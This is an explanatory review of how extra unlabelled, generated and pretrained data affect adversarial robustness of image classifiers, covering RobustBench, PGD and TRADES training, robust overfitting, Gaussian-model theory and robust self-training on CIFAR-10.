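# Extra Unlabelled Data and Adversarial Robustness: Does It Help, and Should Benchmark Comparisons Exclude It?

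## What is adversarial robustness, and what counts as extra data?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to give the right answer even after someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Ordinary training makes these networks accurate but fragile. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences, an ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% after an attack that shifts each colour value by at most about 3% of its range. Networks trained to resist such attacks do better, and they improve considerably more when they learn from more images than the standard training set holds. The extra images can help even if they are unlabelled or produced by a generative model.

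### The perturbation limit

An attack starts from an image *x* with correct label *y*. The attacker adds a perturbation *δ*, which has one number for every colour value in the image. If the classifier gives *x* + *δ* a label other than *y*, the attack succeeds and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Without a limit on *δ*, the attacker could paint over a horse with a ship, and this would count as a success. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, therefore defines attacks relative to a set of allowed perturbations, small enough that the true label should stay the same.

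The most common limit applies to each colour value separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, no value may change by more than 8/255, which researchers write as ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ 8/255 (the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest absolute entry). Image files usually store colours as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the limit is eight steps. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 250, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 242 to 255, the maximum. This barely changes the pixel's shade. But a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker chooses the direction of each change, so thousands of tiny changes can all contribute to the same wrong answer.

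RobustBench also ranks defences against perturbations with a bounded ℓ2 norm (the square root of the summed squares). For ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, it uses an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 instead of 8/255. Even within 8/255, a perturbation can change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a small study with human volunteers that this happens to roughly a tenth of the attacked images.

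### Measuring robustness

Researchers usually test robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, horse and truck. The original training set contains 50,000 of these images, and the test set contains the other 10,000. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly.

Robust accuracy should be the share of images that the model classifies correctly under *every* allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound because a better attack might succeed where this one failed, so a weak attack makes a poor defence look good.

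This was a real problem in the field's early years. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a fixed battery that leaves nothing for the tester to tune. Four attacks run one after another, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

- a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size and raises the classifier's ordinary training loss
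- the same search with a different loss, built from the gaps between the classifier's top scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works only by querying the model

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but two of them, and more than ten points lower for 13. AutoAttack remains the standard test. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), for example, use it as their main measure in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Robust accuracy figures from before 2020 mostly come from weaker attacks and tend to be a few points too high.

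### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here *θ* is the network's weights, *L* is the loss (how badly the prediction misses the label) and *ε* is the perturbation limit. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

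Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ indicates, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The method keeps only the sign, moves the value by a fixed amount *α* in the harmful direction, and then applies the projection Π, which pulls anything outside the limit back to its edge. (The name has "descent" in it because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

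Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 and seven steps of size 2. Under these settings, the red value of 120 from the earlier example can move between 112 and 128. The attack begins at a random point in that range, say 125. If the gradient there is positive, the value goes to 127. If it is positive again, the next step would land on 129, which is out of range, so the projection sets the value to 128. All 3,072 values move at once in this way. After the seventh step, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, which keeps its original label. The next time that image comes up, the attack starts over against a network whose weights have changed.

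The resulting network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step version of the attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy, so training for robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and looked to larger networks for improvement.

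### TRADES and its label-free term

In the min-max objective the label does double duty: the attack pushes the prediction away from *y*, and training pulls it back towards *y*. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two jobs. A model can fail on an attacked image because it already had the clean image wrong, or because it had the image right but the decision boundary lay within the attacker's reach. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each kind of failure:

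$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\left(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\right)\right]$$

The accuracy term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The stability term measures how much the prediction can change when the image is perturbed within the limit, and the weight *β* (1/*λ* in the original notation) sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised *β* from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%.

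The stability term does not include the label *y*. Suppose a network rates a clean image 90% horse and 10% deer, and the worst perturbed version 60% horse and 40% deer. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice for *D*, the penalty is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. With the same ratings, the penalty would be the same even if the picture showed a cat. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that more unlabelled images therefore allow a better estimate of this term.

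### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, however long they train, but adversarially trained networks can get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), when the schedule first cut the learning rate. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On ImageNet, robust accuracy dropped from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5%, though the final figure varied widely.

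Much apparent progress disappeared once plain adversarial training was stopped at its peak. Its robust error was then 43.2%, against the 43.4% reported for TRADES under the same kind of attack. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by looking at test performance, which can only make the error look lower, but the published TRADES figure also depended on stopping early. The advantage that had seemed to come from TRADES's new loss function came largely from when training ended.

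They then tried the standard remedies, including penalties on large weights and several ways of distorting or blending the training images. Only semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images, did much better than early stopping, and even then accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch.

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports that robust overfitting appears when the attack used in training is strong, but not when it is weak. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to networks memorising "one-hot" labels, which put all the probability on a single class. Huang and colleagues judge that large amounts of generated data are arguably the most effective cure so far.

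### Four kinds of extra data

"Extra data" covers several things, and arguments about it often go wrong because people have different ones in mind.

**Labelled external data** are real images from outside the original training set, labelled by people. Few benchmarks come with many such images, but SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers, has 531,000 in addition to its usual 73,000 labelled images.

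**Unlabelled external data** are real images without labels from outside the benchmark. The best-known example comes from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Carmon and colleagues used an image classifier to find another 500,000 images in that collection that resembled the CIFAR-10 classes. Because these images share a source with CIFAR-10, they match it more closely than the external data most practitioners could hope to find.

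**Generated data** are samples from a generative model, now nearly always a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. The supply is unlimited in principle, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best classifier on 300 million generated images. In the standard recipe, the generator is trained only on the original training set, so no new photographs are added. A generator trained on outside images, however, could carry information from those images into the classifier.

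**Data that enter through pretrained weights** are the easiest to overlook, because they never appear in the training set. Training starts from a network that has already learned from another dataset, instead of from random weights. Carmon and colleagues compared their method with one that first trains a network adversarially on a larger labelled dataset and then moves it to CIFAR-10. In their ImageNet experiments, Huang and colleagues start from published weights of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and add 4 million generated images, so a count of the images in the training run would miss the data DINOv3 had learned from.

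### Pseudo-labels

The accuracy term in TRADES, like the whole of the original min-max objective, still needs a label for every image. Carmon and colleagues supply the missing labels by training an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the labelled images and using its prediction for each unlabelled image as a "pseudo-label". They then train a new network for robustness on both sets together, treating the pseudo-labels as true labels. The first classifier doesn't need to be robust because it only labels unaltered images, and ordinary training is better at that. It will mislabel some of them, presumably more often the less an image resembles the original training set.

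Semi-supervised adversarial training uses both labelled and pseudo-labelled images. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, write its objective as a weighted sum in which the average adversarial loss on labelled images has weight *γ* and the average on pseudo-labelled images has weight 1 − *γ*. Setting *γ* = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training on the labelled images alone. With 50,000 labelled and 500,000 unlabelled images, only one image in eleven is labelled, but *γ* = 0.3 would give the labelled images 30% of the weight, which is sensible when their labels are more reliable. The same procedure works for generated images, although some generators can also produce an image of a requested class, which then serves as the label.

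### Two questions

The top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. TRADES, which uses only the original training set, has 84.92% and 53.08%. The top network was trained with 300 million generated images, but it is also far larger, trained for much longer and benefits from five years of smaller refinements. So one empirical question is whether extra data itself makes classifiers more robust, and if so, which kinds help, by how much and with what drawbacks.

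The other question is whether a fair comparison of methods should exclude extra data or count it as part of what is being tested. Croce and colleagues write that extra data gives "a clear advantage" in both kinds of accuracy, and their leaderboard marks the entries that use it. Many researchers go further and compare only defences trained on the same images, because they think a better score should reflect a better method. But a method can also consist of finding, labelling or generating useful images.

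## Why would robustness need more data, and why might the data need no labels?

Networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that resisted attacks on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of the test images. Its clean accuracy on the test set was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalize. More data is the usual remedy for this kind of failure. To find out how much more data robustness might need, Schmidt and colleagues studied an artificial problem simple enough to analyse exactly.

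### The Gaussian model

The problem has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each data point is a list of *d* numbers. Points in class +1 scatter around a vector *μ*, and points in class −1 scatter around −*μ*:

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g, \qquad y \in \{-1,+1\}, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

Here *g* is Gaussian noise, independent in every entry, and *σ* sets its size. The vector *μ* has length √*d*, so its entries typically have size 1. The noise in each entry is much larger, on the order of *d*^(1/4). If *d* is a trillion, the noise is about 1,000 times the size of the signal, so a single entry gives almost no information about the class. But a learner that knows *μ* can combine all the entries to identify the class almost perfectly.

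The learner has to estimate *μ* from examples. The obvious way is to multiply each point by its label, so that both classes line up, and take the average:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The classifier assigns a new point *x* to class +1 if *θ*ᵀ*x* is positive and to class −1 otherwise. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if the noise is at most a certain constant times *d*^(1/4), one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, however large *d* is.

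If the attacker can change every entry by up to *ε*, the averaging rule reaches 99% robust accuracy with a number of examples proportional to *ε*²√*d*. With fewer than about *ε*²√*d*/log *d* examples, up to a constant factor, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of practically one half, no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. This bound covers neural networks and algorithms with unlimited computing power. For a fixed *ε*, robust learning therefore needs roughly √*d* times as many examples as ordinary learning.

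### Where the gap comes from

For a linear classifier, the reason is visible in a formula that Carmon and colleagues derive. The clean error depends only on the margin, which is the average score of a correctly labelled point divided by the standard deviation of that score. An attack reduces the margin:

$$\text{margin under attack} \;=\; \frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

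The first term is the clean margin, and the second is the damage from the attack. The attacker moves every entry by *ε* in whichever direction reduces the margin, and these small losses add up over all *d* entries to as much as *ε*√*d*/*σ* standard deviations. Random noise does less damage because some of its entries raise the margin and others lower it, so their effects mostly cancel.

A rough estimate of *μ* gives a clean margin of one or two standard deviations, which is enough for decent clean accuracy but is lost at once under attack. More examples make the estimate better. Carmon and colleagues write the noise as *σ* = (*n*₀*d*)^(1/4), where *n*₀ is the number of labelled examples that gives a usable but mediocre clean classifier. After *n* examples the clean margin is about √(*n*/*n*₀), as long as *n* is not too large, while the attack costs up to *ε*(*d*/*n*₀)^(1/4). The two are equal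 when

$$n \approx n_0 \cdot \epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

which is the extra factor in the theorems, apart from constants and the logarithm.

This explains why averaging needs many examples, but not why a cleverer algorithm couldn't manage with fewer. To show that, Schmidt and colleagues consider what anyone could know about *μ* after seeing *n* examples. The best guess is a vector *z* that points roughly the right way but has small entries, because a few noisy examples are weak evidence. Given that knowledge, new positive points scatter around *z* and new negative points around −*z*, with the same spread. If no entry of *z* is larger than *ε*, the attacker can subtract *z* from every positive point and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can separate them, and the attacker doesn't need to know which classifier is in use.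 With a trillion entries, *n*₀ = 1 and 100 examples, a typical entry of *z* is about 0.01 and the largest about 0.07, well within an attacker's limit of 0.25.

The gap depends on the data, however. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every entry is either +1 or −1 and agrees with its class slightly more often than not. Ordinary learning again needs one example, and linear classifiers again need many more to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry back to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it becomes robust from a single example. On MNIST, a benchmark of nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits, a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images that robust training needed. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs, rounding made no significant difference. Building knowledge about the data into the classifier can therefore sometimes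 replace more data, but this is harder to do for photographs.

### From weak pseudo-labels to a robust classifier

In the Gaussian model, the learner lacks enough information about the direction of *μ*. Unlabelled points carry most of that information too, since they scatter around *μ* and −*μ*, which lie on the same line. Carmon and colleagues give these points pseudo-labels and train on them, a procedure called self-training, and their Theorem 2 shows that it works in this model.

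It begins with *n*₀ labelled points, whose average gives a first classifier. Its expected clean error is at most one third, and it has no useful robustness. This classifier assigns a pseudo-label to each of *ñ* unlabelled points. The final classifier is the average of the unlabelled points, each multiplied by its pseudo-label. This average has two parts:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \gamma\mu + \text{averaged noise}$$

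*γ* is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones, so if two thirds are correct, *γ* is one third. A point with a correct label contributes +*μ* to the sum, a point with a wrong label contributes −*μ*, and every point adds noise. The wrong labels shrink the signal without changing its direction, and a linear classifier depends only on direction. As *ñ* grows, the noise averages out and the final classifier gets closer to the direction of *μ*, even if a third of the labels supplied by the first classifier are wrong.

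The pseudo-labels are not independent of the noise, because the first classifier computed each one from the noisy point. But each pseudo-label depends on the point along only one direction. In the other *d* − 1 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and cancels as usual. The proof bounds the noise in the remaining direction separately.

Under the theorem, *n*₀ labelled points and *n*₀ · 288*ε*²√(*d*/*n*₀) unlabelled points are enough for an expected robust error of at most 0.1%. If all the points are labelled, the same guarantee takes *n*₀ · 4*ε*²√(*d*/*n*₀) points. Both numbers grow at the same rate with *d*, so the extra examples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled if their number is increased by a constant factor.

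The model's assumptions favour self-training in one respect. Whether the first classifier mislabels a point depends on noise that is unrelated to the rest of the point, so its mistakes cancel when the points are averaged. But if a classifier mislabels most pictures of white cats as dogs, its mistakes are all alike, and averaging more of those pictures would reinforce them.

Two other groups published results on the same model within weeks. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proved that one label and a number of unlabelled points proportional to *ε*²√*d* are enough for 99% robust accuracy. It uses the same procedure as Carmon and colleagues but assumes that the noise is at most 1/32 of *d*^(1/4). This makes the one-label classifier so accurate in high dimensions that practically all its pseudo-labels are correct. The result is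 therefore more striking than Theorem 2 in how few labels it needs, but weaker evidence that bad labels do little harm.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use no pseudo-labels. They find the direction in which the unlabelled points vary most, which is close to the line through *μ* and −*μ*, and use one labelled point to decide which end belongs to which class. This clearly separates the roles of the two kinds of data, but their guarantee requires a number of unlabelled points proportional to *d*, not √*d*. *Robust Alignment* (2026) analyses the same model and again concludes that closing the gap between clean and robust error needs on the order of √*d* additional unlabelled points.

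### A worked example

When *n*₀ = 1, the perturbation limit *ε* is 1/4 and *d* = 10¹², the noise *σ* is 1,000 and *ε*²√(*d*/*n*₀) is 62,500. One labelled point gives a clean margin of about one standard deviation, or roughly 84% clean accuracy. An attack can reduce that margin by 250 standard deviations. A classifier built from the exact *μ* would have a clean margin of 1,000 standard deviations, and the same reduction would still leave 750.

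| Training data | Number of points | Expected robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | up to about 283 | about 50% at best, for any algorithm |
| Labelled | 250,000 | at least 99.9%, by averaging |
| One labelled, the rest unlabelled | 18 million | at least 99.9%, by self-training |

The first number is 62,500 divided by 8 ln *d*, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the others are 4 and 288 times 62,500. Unlike the guarantee of failure, the two guarantees of success also assume that 62,500 exceeds certain constants, which Carmon and colleagues prove exist but do not calculate.

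In this example, matching the labelled data should take about twice as many unlabelled points, although the proof, taken at face value, requires 72 times as many. With 84% of the pseudo-labels correct, *γ* is about 0.68. The signal shrinks by this factor, and because noise falls only with the square root of the number of points, making up for the loss takes 1/0.68², or about 2.1, times as many points. The proof's figure is much higher because it assumes only that *γ* is at least 1/6, which gives a factor of 36, and a loose bound on the noise doubles that.

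The constants matter more at the dimension of actual images. With *d* = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and the other settings unchanged, the lower bound on the number of examples needed for robust learning is 0.05, which is no restriction. The bound exceeds one example only when *d* reaches nearly four million. (The limit of 1/4 is also relative to the typical entry of *μ*, so it cannot be compared with 8/255.) The theorem proves that a large gap can exist and shows how it grows, but it cannot be used to determine whether 50,000 images are too few for CIFAR-10 or how many would be enough.

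For real images, the evidence that robustness needs more data comes from experiments. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, the largest of the three, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### Irrelevant data

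The unlabelled points in Theorem 2 come from the same two classes as the labelled ones. Images collected from elsewhere will include some that belong to no class. Carmon and colleagues model this by drawing only a fraction *α* of the unlabelled points from the two classes and the rest from noise centred at zero.

Self-training still works, but the total number of unlabelled points has to grow by a factor of 1/*α*². The irrelevant points add as much noise to the average as the rest but no signal, so the signal's length is multiplied by *α*. If half the points in the worked example were irrelevant, the guarantee would require 72 million points, 36 million of them relevant. If nine in ten were irrelevant, it would require 1.8 billion, 180 million of them relevant. Carmon and colleagues also prove that, apart from a constant, self-training cannot do better than this.

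Adding irrelevant data to a fixed stock of relevant data makes the final classifier worse, so there is good reason to filter a large image collection before using it. In the last case, the unfiltered collection has to contain 180 million relevant points, whereas someone who could pick out the relevant points would need only 18 million.

Pure noise is a fairly harmless kind of irrelevant data. Carmon and colleagues note that the conclusions would be similar if the irrelevant points had their own centre, as long as its direction was nearly unrelated to *μ*. The theorem does not cover images that systematically resemble the wrong class.

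### Does the argument hold for other data?

Zhai and colleagues have a result that assumes nothing about the shape of the data. For any classifier *f*, with high probability over the labelled sample,

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \Pr\left[\,f \text{ changes its answer somewhere within the limit}\,\right] \;+\; \text{bound on the clean error}$$

The first term uses no labels, much like the stability term in TRADES. The second is the usual estimate from labelled data, with an allowance for how flexible the classifier is. Uesato and colleagues start from the same split and cite the network of Mądry and colleagues, which has 87% clean and 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mistakes on clean images account for only 13 of its 54 points of robust error. The other 41 points, which unlabelled images can address, come from answers that change under attack.

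The inequality is true, but it does not show how many unlabelled images are needed to make a classifier both stable and accurate. Stability alone is worthless, because a classifier can achieve it by answering "horse" for every image.

In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) quantify the data needed for robust learning. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory fixes a class of possible classifiers and asks how many examples guarantee a low error whatever the distribution of the data. For ordinary learning, the answer depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible combination. Attias and colleagues use a stricter count, VC_U, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every combination while also giving each point's entire perturbation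 set a single label. Because of this added condition, VC_U is never larger than the VC dimension and can be far smaller.

Their algorithm resembles robust self-training:

1. For every classifier in the class, count a point as a mistake if the answer changes anywhere within the perturbation limit. This rules out many ways of fitting the labelled data.
2. Use the labelled data to find a classifier with a low ordinary error.
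3. Label the unlabelled data with it.
4. Run a robust learning algorithm on those pseudo-labelled data.

If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, the number of labels the semi-supervised algorithm needs grows with VC_U, apart from logarithmic factors. It needs about as many unlabelled examples as a fully supervised robust learner would need labelled ones. For some classes, supervised learning needs at least on the order of *n* labels, where *n* can be arbitrarily large, while the semi-supervised algorithm needs only a constant number of labels and on the order of *n* unlabelled examples. Ordinary PAC learning has no comparable gap. This is the best theoretical reason to think that Theorem 2 reflects something about robustness rather than a peculiarity of Gaussian data.

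The favourable result depends heavily on the assumption of zero robust error. Suppose the best classifier in the class has a robust error of *η*. With few labels, the algorithm guarantees an error of about 3*η*. Reducing this to about *η* may take as many labels as in the supervised case, even with perfect knowledge of the distribution of the unlabelled data. If *η* is 20%, the guaranteed error is about 60%, which is worse than random guessing in the two-class problems that the theory covers. Robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 still make many errors, so the favourable result may not apply to them.

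Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, reach a more cautious conclusion in a different set-up. Their attacker shifts the whole data distribution within a budget, and their learner gives unlabelled points soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes. Their bound on the error under attack holds only if the labelled share of the data exceeds a threshold, the "minimal supervision ratio", which depends on how well the class of classifiers suits the data. Changing the method's settings can lower this threshold, but doing so weakens the bound.

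Najafi and colleagues also explain that some such condition is unavoidable because unlabelled inputs are useless for classification without an assumption about how inputs relate to labels. A wrong assumption can make accuracy worse. The Gaussian model builds in the right one, since its two classes form separate clouds. For photographs, the corresponding assumption is that an ordinary classifier already labels most of them correctly.

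### Is the shortage one of data or of method?

Two papers from 2026 seem at first to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that when some classifier in the class has zero robust error, the number of labelled examples needed for robust PAC learning grows only in proportion to the VC dimension. The best earlier bound was exponential. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proves the same result and extends it to the case where every classifier makes some errors. Their bounds match those for ordinary learning up to constants, whatever perturbations the attacker uses, so in this sense robustness needs no extra data.

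Both claims can be true because the PAC bounds cover the least favourable distribution, while the Gaussian model is a distribution on which ordinary learning is very easy. For linear classifiers in *d* dimensions, ordinary learning on the least favourable distribution already takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, and robust learning takes at most a constant multiple of that. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs one example instead of a trillion, and robust learning needs some hundreds of thousands, which is also far below the worst case. Ordinary classifiers do well on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 images, so in this respect image data look more like the easy case, in which a gap between ordinary and robust learning is possible.

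Theorists treat adversarial training as an approximation of robust empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the classifier in a class that makes the fewest errors on attacked training data. That rule can fail however many examples it gets, and for some classes with a VC dimension of one, so can every other rule that picks a classifier from the class. The 2026 algorithms avoid this by bagging, which means they run the same minimisation on many random subsets of the data and let the resulting classifiers vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri include each example in a subset with probability one half, and Montasser samples with replacement.

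The drawback is the amount of computation required. Montasser shows that a learner that relies only on such minimisation runs may need exponentially many of them in the VC dimension, and that more data cannot make up for using fewer runs. For linear classifiers the number is smaller, about *d*.

Some robust overfitting could therefore come from the training method rather than from too little data. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting over adversarially trained networks might reduce it, but they leave this for future work. Their learner should also improve the semi-supervised algorithm of Attias and colleagues, which can use any robust learner in its last step. The number of unlabelled examples needed would then grow in proportion to the VC dimension, while the number of labelled examples would still depend on the smaller VC_U.

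Robustness needs more data partly because the classifier must withstand every allowed perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relaxes this goal to withstanding all but a small share of them. For some classes of classifiers, the relaxed goal takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while full robustness can take arbitrarily many. A defence that met only the relaxed goal could still score badly on RobustBench, because AutoAttack searches for the rare perturbations that fool the classifier.

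### When more data hurts

More data can also make a robust classifier worse on unaltered inputs. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) trained a robust and an ordinary linear classifier on the same Gaussian data and measured how much higher the robust one's loss was on unaltered test points. Whether this difference shrinks as the training set grows depends on how the perturbation limit *ε* compares with the size of the entries of *μ*, which is the signal in each entry.

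In their set-up, the loss is linear and the weights have a maximum size. The ordinary learner gives every entry full weight, with the sign of its estimated mean. The robust learner does so only if the estimated mean is larger than *ε*, since the attacker could otherwise reverse the entry's contribution, and it gives all other entries no weight. Suppose *ε* is larger than the true signal. With few examples, some estimates exceed *ε* by chance, and the robust learner uses those entries, which helps on clean data. With more examples, the estimates settle near their true values, below *ε*, and the robust learner drops one entry after another, so the difference between the two classifiers grows with every added example.

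If *ε* is smaller than the signal, the difference first grows and later shrinks towards zero. For a signal of 1 and noise of 2 per entry, the formula of Chen and colleagues guarantees that the difference grows for at least the first 18 examples when *ε* is 0.9, and for at least the first 36 when *ε* is 0.99. This growing stage lengthens without limit as *ε* approaches the signal.

The difference between the robust and ordinary classifiers could grow because the ordinary one improves faster. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) therefore examines the robust classifier's own clean loss. When the classifier is trained against a weak attacker, more data always lowers this loss. When *ε* is slightly below the signal, the loss falls, rises for a while and falls again as data is added. When *ε* equals or exceeds the signal, every additional example beyond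 some point raises the loss.

To show that this does not depend on the linear loss, Min and colleagues built a small two-dimensional problem in which they could count misclassifications. Pairs of points from opposite classes face each other across a line. To protect one point from a large perturbation, the learner moves the boundary past the opposite point, which it then misclassifies, so more training data leads to more errors. In their simulations with support vector machines and linear regression, more data also raised the clean error.

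The harm in these results is to clean performance, and it appears when the attacker is nearly as strong as the signal or stronger. If *ε* exceeds the signal in every entry, the attacker can make the two classes identical, and no amount of data will produce a robust classifier. Carmon and colleagues keep *ε* below half the size of a typical entry, and in the simulations of Min and colleagues, more data still helped steadily when *ε* was half the signal strength. Photographs have no single signal strength to compare with 8/255. Some of the features an ordinary classifier relies on may well be weak enough for an attacker to reverse. If so, training a robust classifier on more data would make it ignore those features and lose some clean accuracy.

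## How much do real unlabelled images help?

In 2019, two groups used photographs to test what the Gaussian model had suggested. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set and reached 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 55.4% for TRADES at the time. Uesato and colleagues drew on the same image collection and also beat TRADES. Under a strong attack, however, 200,000 extra images improved their network of the usual depth by less than a point, and 500,000 made it worse. AutoAttack later confirmed most of the gain Carmon and colleagues reported, so the weaker result from Uesato and colleagues needs explaining.

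### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues call their method robust self-training. An ordinary classifier supplies the pseudo-labels, and a new network then trains for robustness on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together. It uses the TRADES loss, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the stability term and *β* set to 6. Each batch held 128 labelled and 128 pseudo-labelled images, which gave the two sets equal weight (*γ* = 0.5 in the semi-supervised objective given earlier). Because there were ten times as many pseudo-labelled images, the 39,000 training steps used each of them only about ten times, compared with about 100 times for each labelled image.

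Both networks were Wide ResNets with 28 layers and a width factor of 10, a common design for CIFAR-10. The first, which only supplied pseudo-labels, classified 96.0% of the unaltered test images correctly.

### Choosing images from 80 Million Tiny Images

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, which held 79.3 million 32-by-32-pixel images. Its creators built it by entering keywords into image search engines and shrinking the results. Most of the images show things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the keywords are unreliable labels.

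Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. For the eleventh class, they used a million random pictures whose keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10. The classifier correctly distinguished CIFAR-10 images from the rest of the collection 93.8% of the time. For each CIFAR-10 class, they then took the 50,000 pictures that the classifier most confidently assigned to that class.

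Before this selection, they discarded every picture close to a CIFAR-10 test image, because near-copies in the training data would inflate the test score. The cut-off was an ℓ2 distance of 2,000 with colours on a scale from 0 to 255, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 36 steps per colour value. This wide margin removed about 13.5 million pictures, a sixth of the collection, most of which were almost certainly not near-copies of test images.

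The final set still contained errors. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal, and Carmon and colleagues estimated that 90% to 95% of the images were relevant. They chose not to tune the selection further, partly because anyone using the method elsewhere would also have imperfect data.

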